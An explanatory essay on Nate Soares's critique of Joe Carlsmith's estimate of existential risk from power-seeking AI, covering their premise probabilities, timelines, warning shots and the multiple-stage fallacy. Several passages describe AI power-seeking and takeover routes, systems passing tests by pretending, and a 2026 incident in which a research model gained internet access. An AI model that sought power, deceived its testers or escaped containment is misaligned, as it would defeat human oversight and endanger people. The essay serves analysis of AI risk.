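# Nate Soares's critique of Joe Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI

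## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares (2021) put it at 77%, but said even that seemed a bit too low to him.

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event, such as extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could still realistically reach. To estimate the risk, he split the route to catastrophe into six claims, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. Soares argued that the probabilities were too low, and that multiplying them might have led Carlsmith to a low estimate whatever he thought about AI. Either complaint could be right without the other, so they need separate treatment.

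Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the estimate at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving (Forethought, *Joe Carlsmith*). He had joined full-time in 2019 and came to lead its worldview investigations team, which tried to set out the organisation's main beliefs about AI so that an outsider could check them, he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he said he had helped write Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave.

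Soares left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He was its executive director in 2021. He later became president when Malo Bourgon, who already handled much of the day-to-day management, took over the senior leadership role. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that a superintelligent AI made with today's methods would almost certainly end human life, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

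The exchange began when Open Philanthropy asked several people, including Soares, to review Carlsmith's draft. It planned to pass their answers to Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version, according to the instructions at the top of another reviewer's form (Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*). Soares published his comments with Carlsmith's replies inserted. He had also quickly drafted some responses to those replies but did not want to tidy them up, so Rob Bensinger, who later co-wrote *The Problem* (2025) with Soares, summarised a few of them. Soares's final responses on many points are therefore available only in Bensinger's partial paraphrase.

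### The systems in question

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
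- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not be choosing the plan to further an objective of its own. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold lower than "superintelligence", which usually means beating humans at nearly everything. He warned that some systems that meet his threshold might not be very threatening.

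Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is not misaligned in this sense, since it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. Not every misaligned system threatens the future, either. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends power to one town and neglects another. People may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to gain more computing power or to stop anyone from removing it.

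The dangerous case is misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith shortens to "PS". He expects it because of instrumental convergence, an old idea in the field. Money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objectives will usually have an incentive to seek them. As an example, he cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to control the movable blocks and ramps. Carlsmith concedes that this was a toy environment and that it is unclear how much planning the AIs did.

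A system is practically PS-misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways on some input it would actually receive once in use. A system that would do this only on inputs it never receives is practically PS-aligned, but not fully PS-aligned, since full PS-alignment requires good behaviour on every physically possible input. So developers can achieve practical PS-alignment partly by limiting what a system can do and what situations it encounters.

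### The six premises

Every premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith took this mostly from other people's forecasts and his own sense of the trend. One model he cites, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. He invited readers with other forecasts to put in their own number.

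2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. Planning and strategic awareness look useful for much of the work people want AI to do. They might also come along uninvited, as a by-product of the cheapest training methods. The missing 20% is mainly the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work just as well.

3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult. He was much less sure about practical alignment, since training hard against any visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should catch many of the problems that remain. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but he regarded that as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking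 out for.

4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65%. Given premises 2 and 3, tempting but misaligned systems are available, and some developers will be less careful than others. Against this, Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots first, meaning failures serious enough to alarm the world but not to end human control.

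5. The power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and there is a long way from there to losing control of the world, particularly if AI improves gradually and people have time to react. But a world that has already failed at the first four steps is, he thought, in a dire position.

6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%. The remaining 5% covers the chance that the AI systems would go on to create a good future by themselves. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought about this one very much.

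The third and fifth premises lower Carlsmith's estimate the most. They are also where he relies most on people noticing problems and acting on them.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. To get the chance that several claims all hold, one multiplies conditional probabilities in order, by what is called the chain rule:

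P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith estimates that APS systems become feasible in 65 out of 100 possible futures. There are also strong incentives to build them in 80% of those 65, or 52. In 40% of those 52, or about 21, aligned systems are also much harder to build than misaligned ones. The other three premises reduce the number in the same way.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
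|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The rule is exact and does not require the premises to be independent of one another, but each number must be conditional on the earlier premises. The 40% for premise 5 is Carlsmith's probability that AI disempowers humanity in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His unconditional probability of disempowerment, on these figures, is about 5.4%. Using 5.4% for premise 5 would count the same doubts twice and give a total of 0.7%.

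The table also shows how little of the low total comes from doubts about whether the technology will arrive. Set premise 1 to 100%, leave the rest alone, and the product is still only 7.9%. (In practice the other numbers might move too, since a world that gets APS systems early has had less time to prepare.)

### The three-premise version

In an appendix Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises. This is the version that Soares takes up first, and his 77% is his own product for it. Carlsmith's figures are:

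1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. It will be much more difficult to build practically PS-aligned systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that are at least superficially attractive to deploy, given 1: 35%.
3. Deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe, given 1 and 2: 20%.

The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith again rounds to 5%.

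The 35% corresponds to the 40% in the long version, and it is lower because the short version drops the premise about incentives. The 40% assumed a world with strong incentives to build APS systems. The 35% also covers worlds without them, and Carlsmith says in a footnote that a misaligned system would have more trouble looking attractive enough to deploy in those worlds. If the probability is 40% in the four-fifths of worlds with strong incentives, it must be 15% in the other fifth for the average to be 35%.

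The short version leaves out a requirement, so it covers every scenario that the long version does and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version. The gap is well within the rounding, since Carlsmith gave his numbers to the nearest five points, and it matters little except to show how rough those numbers are.

### Carlsmith's own cautions

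Carlsmith knew that some people distrust arguments of this kind, and he cited Yudkowsky's name for the problem, the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He listed three ways that assigning probabilities to a long chain of premises can go wrong.

People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. The 0.7% total above is an extreme case of this error. The estimate may also depend on how many premises the author happened to use. If people won't go above 90% for any premise, a three-premise argument can't exceed 73% and a six-premise argument can't exceed 53%, even when both describe the same events. The conclusion might also be true even if some of the premises are false.

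Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version to address the second problem and perhaps the first. He also rewrote the argument in "positive" terms, as a series of ways for things to turn out fine. He didn't claim much for either version. By then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he had deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement at 5% is weak evidence that the figure is sound.

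He also thought the opposite error was possible, because an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen. Some outcomes do need many conditions, and a bias in one method of estimating does not show that another method is better.

Carlsmith was very uncertain about the total. Using low-end and high-end values for all six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Modest changes to all six probabilities can change their product a lot. Carlsmith's probabilities have a geometric mean of 61% (the single value that would give the same product if used for all six premises). Raising that mean to 86% raises the total to 40%.

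Carlsmith says he tried, hazily, to allow for two more general doubts when choosing his probabilities. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who worried about it, which he expected to colour his thinking. He doesn't say how much he adjusted for these doubts, so readers can't undo the adjustment.

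The third problem on his list makes the 5% a lower bound on what he was trying to estimate. A catastrophe follows if all six premises hold, but one could also happen if some of them fail. A developer might accidentally release a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, even with no strong incentive to do so. Systems that do not meet the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith guessed that such cases would add another percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

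## Soares's probabilities and his reasons for them

Soares gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He calls these numbers "very quick-and-dirty" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, so their exact values matter less than the size of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
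|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| 3. Misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | about 17 |

Disagreement about when the systems will arrive explains little of the gap between their estimates. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% and kept his other two numbers, his total would have risen from 4.6% to 6%. Adopting only Soares's second number would have raised it to 12%, and only the third to 22%. If APS systems do arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's figures imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%. Of the 23% chance of survival that Soares allowed, 15 points come from the chance that the systems don't arrive by 2070. According to Bensinger's summary, he would give much better odds of survival if AGI came after 2070. AGI, or artificial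 general intelligence, usually means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

Soares and Carlsmith were estimating slightly different things. Instead of the definition of APS systems, Soares used his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI as one capable of "long and deep cognitive chains, sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". The Scary Stuff is mainly technology, such as self-replicating nanomachines, that would let its owner kill everyone or take control of the world. Soares doesn't require strategic awareness, and he counts almost any AI that can design a working device as a planner. Carlsmith answered that an AI without strategic awareness would have no reason to seek power.

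Soares's idea of advanced AI is narrower in one respect, because an AI can meet Carlsmith's capability threshold and still be far from able to build nanomachines. This difference skews the ratios in the table. Soares's 85% is for a harder achievement than Carlsmith's 65%, so they disagree about timelines by more than the ratio of 1.3 suggests. Soares's last 95% is about a more dangerous class of machine, which accounts for some of the 4.75 ratio, as he noticed himself.

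All of Soares's numbers rest on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in power to take over the world against any opposition. He thinks the main obstacle to getting one is the quality of one's thinking, since living cells already build molecular machines and anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire strangers to do laboratory work. He also expects the value of thinking to rise in jumps as its quality improves. A nanomachine design that is 90% right doesn't have 90% of the effect, and he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time.

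Carlsmith doubted the first example because the earliest aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then improved steadily. He found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing. A reader pointed out that 200,000 of the million hours would be enough to raise one of the children and train it as an engineer. Carlsmith also found takeover stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares thought these, along with the direct hacking of human minds and undiscovered physics, were easily enough for a takeover. Both had little evidence beyond analogies, and much of the later disagreement returns to this point.

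### Timelines

Soares thought AI had plausibly come further between 1970 and 2021 than it still had to go. His more distinctive argument was that the remaining obstacles to AGI had become harder to name. Fifteen years earlier, people could explain that AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images or play Go. By 2021 computers could do both, and people pressed to name new obstacles tended to become vague.

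Soares called his own position "the penultimate epistemic state". He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but he wouldn't have been very shocked to hear of one. He thought AGI might take twenty years or two, and if it took two, he would have no grounds to say that some other milestone should have come first.

Carlsmith compared AI with brain emulation, the attempt to copy a human brain in software. Neuroscience has made impressive progress for more than fifty years, but the brain is so complicated that researchers may still be less than halfway there. AI could turn out the same way. He also pointed out that people have to understand a technology fairly well to list the hurdles that remain. Engineers can do this for very fast interstellar spacecraft, but nobody understood intelligence that well, so the lack of a list was weak evidence that little remained to be done. That seems right, although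 the lack of a list is equally weak evidence for long timelines. Carlsmith wouldn't have been very surprised by AGI in five years, but he thought two was "pushing it".

Soares named two unsolved hurdles, programming and theorem proving, but said that good versions of either would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". Bensinger reports that Soares later conceded this was slightly exaggerated, but was still willing to make the claim about certain kinds of theorem proving.

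Good versions of both now exist. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). On programming, the evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

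Nvidia's chief executive has declared that full AGI has arrived, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. By Soares's standard it hasn't, since no AI has shown that it can think its way to world-ending technology. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a 2026 forum post, describes the year's mathematical breakthroughs as revolutionary but says only that AGI will most likely exist by 2040. Soares's hair's breadth could still turn out to be a year or fourteen years, and his claim holds only if it is short.

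The speed of progress clearly favours Soares, but its pattern is closer to the one Carlsmith cited from Cotra's work, in which AI masters short tasks well before long ones. Soares suspected that much of the remaining progress would come at once, after one or two more insights. The rise in AI's time horizon from one hour to 27 hours fits Carlsmith's view better, although it has been so fast that the practical difference may be small.

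### Alignment in the time available

Soares gives the second premise 95% because he expects alignment to be just hard enough that nobody finishes it between when the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI and when somebody deploys one. He says he isn't claiming that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He compares hoping that it will be easy to saying "maybe my code won't have bugs". His evidence is that evolution selected humans very strongly for having children, and humans still invented condoms.

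The phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" also accounts for much of the 95%. Soares expected developers to release systems under pressure whether or not they looked good, while Carlsmith imagined developers who would need a system to look reasonably good first. In one of Soares's examples, an AI draws up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, despite colleagues' warnings that this only hides the problem. In another, a team deploys a system it knows is unsafe because a foreign government has a copy and will do something worse with it next week. Soares thought the future would be more like *Catch-22*, where everyone bungles, than *Saving Private Ryan*, where people do their duty.

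Carlsmith found the second example "pretty imaginable". He didn't believe the first, at least in such a blatant form, because he thought the head of a major AI company who saw a literal plan for killing everyone would do more than order a retraining. He added that incompetence can also make people too cautious, as it arguably has with nuclear power and cloning.

Carlsmith disagreed with Soares mainly about how much time researchers would have to work on the problem. He expected them to spend years studying it in systems advanced enough to exhibit it, with help from weaker AIs. He also expected developers to try systems out in limited settings and take away their responsibilities when something went wrong, so he distrusted the image of a single "big red deploy button". He wasn't much persuaded by the analogy to humans, who evolved to reproduce but invented condoms, because evolution wasn't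 watching for misalignment or trying to prevent it. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AIs "just do what you train them to do".

Soares responded to some of the more specific hopes, such as building a system that cares only about producing a plan that another system will rate highly, and not about what happens afterwards. He thought that anyone who could reliably give a powerful AI such a limited goal would already have solved the hard part of alignment. A reader complained in the comments that neither Soares nor Carlsmith had given a decisive argument about inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers trained it towards. The complaint is fair, because Soares's analogy and Carlsmith's reasons to doubt it aren't enough to justify a probability of either 95% or 35%.

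Carlsmith has since moved somewhat closer to Soares's view of how much time people will have. In 2025, explaining his decision to join Anthropic, he wrote that the best hope, apart from luck, was to have AIs that are not yet superintelligent do the safety research. He now expected people to have "relatively little experience" with those AIs, and saw no room for trial and error with the failures that matter most.

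### Warning shots

The last premise accounts for the largest part of the gap. Carlsmith gave 20%, assuming that people would often catch the problem after it had done serious damage but before it was too late. Soares thought this unlikely for two separate reasons.

The first is that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage, but not to kill everyone, has to fall within a narrow band of ability. If capability comes in jumps, developers could pass through the band "in a weekend", and the world would get no warning shot of that size. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his number for premise 5 of the long version, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses control might overlap more than he had allowed. If he raised that number from 40% to 80% and changed nothing else, his six-premise total would be about 10%.

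Soares's second reason is that people would fail to make good use of the warning. He described COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and invited bets on whether the world would now stop gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous to study them. His own bet was "lol no". If governments couldn't stop research that had dubious benefits and the backing of only a handful of academics, he saw no reason to expect them to restrain a technology backed by enormous business interests.

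Carlsmith called this example "fairly compelling", but he pointed to the public reaction to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were far smaller than the pandemic. He also imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He could readily see that leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect it to happen, because it would require an AI in the narrow band.

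So far Soares has won his bet about gain-of-function research, at least as he worded it. He asked whether anyone would stop the work "conclusively, world-wide", and nobody has. President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told US agencies to stop funding dangerous work of this kind in countries such as China, and to suspend other federal funding for it until officials had written a new policy. But the order didn't ban privately funded research, and it doesn't bind other governments.

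Reactions to the AI incidents of 2026 were quicker. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Soares had named "running the AGI on internet-connected computers, unfettered" as one of the more realistic follies, so this change counts a little against his view, although OpenAI made it only after an incident.

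*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* lists other responses. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior leaders, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models, though it worried that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks, not that anyone would lose control of them.

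The post goes too far in concluding that the past year has disproved the old fear of AI going straight from harmless to lethal. None of the 2026 incidents caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage, let alone 50 million deaths. They show that small failures can come before large ones, which is compatible with Soares's claim that large, survivable failures would mostly not occur. Incidents this small can't test that claim.

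They do count against his prediction that a warning shot "probably won't even make a dent" in the momentum of research, since much smaller events have already slowed it. But the effect was small. OpenAI resumed training in less than two weeks, and a sceptic could fairly say that the warning was wasted.

### Later estimates

In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so the note doesn't show whether Soares's arguments had persuaded him. In November 2025 he estimated a "double-digit" chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate is not directly comparable to the earlier 5%, because it has no 2070 deadline and doesn't depend on the six premises. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that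 trying to work out the best available plan in detail had made him more pessimistic.

Not all of Carlsmith's rethinking has gone in that direction. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that an AI might have some use for more power and still not try to take over, since an attempt could fail and the AI might do well enough without one. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the standard argument, had made a similar point and suggested that an AI could get what it wanted by working and trading within the law. Carlsmith accepted that his treatment of this subject was among the weakest parts of the 2021 report. Where takeover is difficult, he no longer sees a clean argument that misaligned AIs will attempt it, only reasons for concern that grow more serious as takeover gets easier. Where takeover is very easy, he thinks something close to the classic argument applies. Soares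 has always thought it will be easy, which helps to explain why he put 95% on the last premise and Carlsmith put 20%.

Soares doesn't seem to have published a successor to the 77%. The thesis of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky sounds more extreme, but it is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it is fairer to compare it with the 90% that his 2021 numbers imply once the systems exist. By that measure, his view has changed only a little. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence because people won't get a second try. He was still giving the same warning in March 2026, on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

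Carlsmith now supports slowing AI development too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that governments and companies should build the ability to slow down or stop when safety requires it. But he worries that an international scheme for doing so could concentrate power dangerously or give authoritarian states an advantage. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up nearly all technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

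## Soares's objection to multiplying stages

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method of splitting an outcome into steps and multiplying their probabilities. He worried that it "has a tendency to give answers that are much too low", and that this tendency had produced most of Carlsmith's result. The idea came from Yudkowsky, who named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016, with a forecast about Donald Trump as his main example.

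### The Trump forecast

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six stages Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki version of Yudkowsky's essay. Six 50% chances multiply to about 2%.

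By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two stages remained, each at 50%, so on Silver's numbers he should have had a 25% chance of the nomination. Prediction markets gave him about 75%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people, but he objected to the 25%. A forecaster could consistently have said 2% in August and 75% in March by giving Trump 40% at each of the first four stages and much better odds at the last two if he got that far.

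Yudkowsky described three errors that people usually make in this kind of estimate, which correspond to Carlsmith's three cautions. People don't condition enough on the earlier stages, they ignore other routes to the outcome, and they choose middling probabilities, which lets a motivated sceptic lower the overall probability by listing more stages. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had made the first error by picturing the spring delegate count while keeping his August opinion of Trump, when he should have revised it for a candidate who had already won four times. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one.

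Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method but agreed that it is hard to condition each stage fully on the earlier ones. People who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the mistake of choosing middling probabilities. To match the market in March, a forecaster needed something like 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, which would have seemed reckless without a market to support them.

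Yudkowsky didn't think missed routes had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital lists one, which is that Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight. But Silver could just as well have failed to condition on the earlier stages, since a forecaster who imagined a decisive delegate win should have given the last stage a probability close to 100%.

Silver published his own explanation in May 2016. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), Silver said the biggest problem was that he had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a formal model. He hadn't built one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and there was too little data. Silver now thought 10% to 12% would have been a better starting figure. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, agreed that the missing model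 was a problem but thought polls had long pointed to Trump. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) doubted that Silver would have revised his starting figure if Trump had lost.

The complex-systems researchers Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam came closer to Yudkowsky's diagnosis. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, they found Silver's explanation basically right but superficial, because he had not allowed for dependence between the stages.

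The gap between 25% and 75% is decent evidence that Silver didn't condition far enough. But it's only one election, and if Wang is right about the polls, Silver could have badly underestimated Trump's chances even without using stages.

### One in 2^n

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares starts with middling probabilities. Suppose someone splits an outcome into n stages and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each one. That usually means a number somewhere around a half, so the product ends up near

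(1/2)^n = 1 in 2^n

If each stage has a 50% probability, six stages give a total of 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith had written both a six-stage and a three-stage version and got 5% from each. Soares pointed out that 5% lies between the two figures and is "strikingly close" to their geometric mean, 4.4%.

The match with the geometric mean doesn't prove much. Carlsmith had no obvious reason to arrive at a figure halfway between the results of two sets of coin flips, unless he let each version influence the other, and he says he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. In the three-premise version, a bias towards 50% on each premise would have raised his overall estimate, because three coin flips give 12.5% and he got 4.6%.

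The probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises are better evidence for Soares. Four of them are 65%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 6.8%, close to the 6.3% chance that four coin flips all land heads. Nearly all of the fall from 100% to 5% therefore comes from four answers near a half, as Soares's theory predicts. But someone who was honestly unsure about four separate questions would give the same answers, so the product can't distinguish bias from uncertainty.

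Soares assigned his own probabilities to the six stages, so it is easy to check whether multiplying them must give a low total. He chose them off the cuff, to the nearest five percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 95% |
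| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 95% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Soares got 69% from the same structure that gave Carlsmith 5%, so the structure alone doesn't determine the result. The bias arises only when someone assigns middling probabilities to the premises. To show that Carlsmith's total is too low, Soares also has to use his arguments about AI to show that Carlsmith should have been more confident about the individual premises.

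Soares had guessed in advance that his six-premise total would be lower than the 77% he got from three. When it was, he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy. He said his real probability of catastrophe was higher than 69%, partly because a catastrophe might not fit Carlsmith's premises and partly because he expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them longer.

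Only about half of the difference supports this reading. Soares was certain about the incentives, so adding them as a premise shouldn't have changed his view of how hard alignment is. Yet he gave the alignment claim 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. This inconsistency lowers the total from 77% to 73% and is unrelated to the number of stages.

The other four points come from the extra stages. The short version has a single premise about misaligned systems disempowering humanity, which Soares put at 95%. The long version splits that premise into three, and his 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 90%. He would have had to assign about 97.5% to each of the two uncertain stages to keep the total at 95%, but he was rounding to the nearest five. This is a small example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The effect could be much larger for someone with less extreme views, but Soares's numbers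 aren't enough to estimate how much larger.

Carlsmith denied padding the argument. He replied that any version needs at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and then everybody has to die as a result. He thought three was close to the minimum, because people can be unsure for largely separate reasons about when AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail at it. Soares granted that the three-premise version was a bit better, since a bias towards 12.5% does less harm than a bias towards 1.5%.

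Soares also wanted Carlsmith to make more use of disjunctive estimates, which give the chance that at least one of several claims holds. Carlsmith answered that his premises leave out few catastrophes. Almost any story in which AI seizes power, he argued, involves capable systems, enormous damage and a permanent loss of control, and the main ones also involve strong incentives to build those systems and a hard alignment problem. He didn't think the exceptions came close to half of the total risk. Even if they did, they would only raise his estimate from 5% to 10%. Soares's main exception was accidental release, which Carlsmith had already listed. The exceptions therefore explain little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

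### Shared causes

Soares's more serious argument was that if the world has already passed one or two surprising stages on someone's list, some underlying force is probably helping it through all of them. The conditional probabilities for the later stages should then be so high that splitting the claim into more stages couldn't push the total down much further. He thought Silver had missed such a force behind Trump's success.

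An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an outcome has six stages, and there are two kinds of world. In an "easy" world, which has a 20% chance of being the real one, each stage succeeds with probability 0.95. In a "hard" world, which has the other 80%, each stage succeeds with probability 0.4. Nobody knows which world is real. Any one stage, considered alone, has a probability of

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51

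Each success is evidence that the world is an easy one, which raises the chance of passing the next stage. Multiplying six 51% chances together as if the stages were independent gives 1.8%, which is therefore too low.

| Stage | Chance that the world is easy, given the earlier successes | Chance of passing this stage | Product so far | Product if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
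| 2 | 37% | 60% | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% | 22% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 82% | 18% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 89% | 89% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 15% | 1.8% |

The true answer is 15%, more than eight times the naive one. After three successes, the fourth stage has a probability of 82%, up from 51% at the start. Multiplication still gives the right answer if the forecaster uses the numbers in the third column. A forecaster who understood the principle but moved only half as far from 51% at each stage would get about 6%.

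The shared cause in this example raises the total a lot, but 15% is still low, and no shared cause could have raised it above 51%, the probability of each stage. This limit matters for Soares's case because a forecaster needs other reasons to believe that the outcome is likely.

Carlsmith agreed with the general point and had tried to apply it. He said that assuming strong incentives and a hard alignment problem raised his probability for the fourth premise "a lot", and he was already considering a higher number for the fifth. His best candidates for a shared cause were a fast or concentrated AI takeoff, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general".

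But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or on how well governments respond. The link would be in people's knowledge, because if some of Yudkowsky's predictions came true, it would make sense to trust the others more. That kind of link affects the calculation in the same way. The "easy" world in the example could be one in which a certain theory is right.

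Carlsmith's remedy was to turn a shared cause into a premise. If Trump's chances really depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that directly, while leaving some chance that he would win anyway. In the invented example, the forecaster would first ask which world is real:

20% × 74% + 80% × 0.4% = 15%

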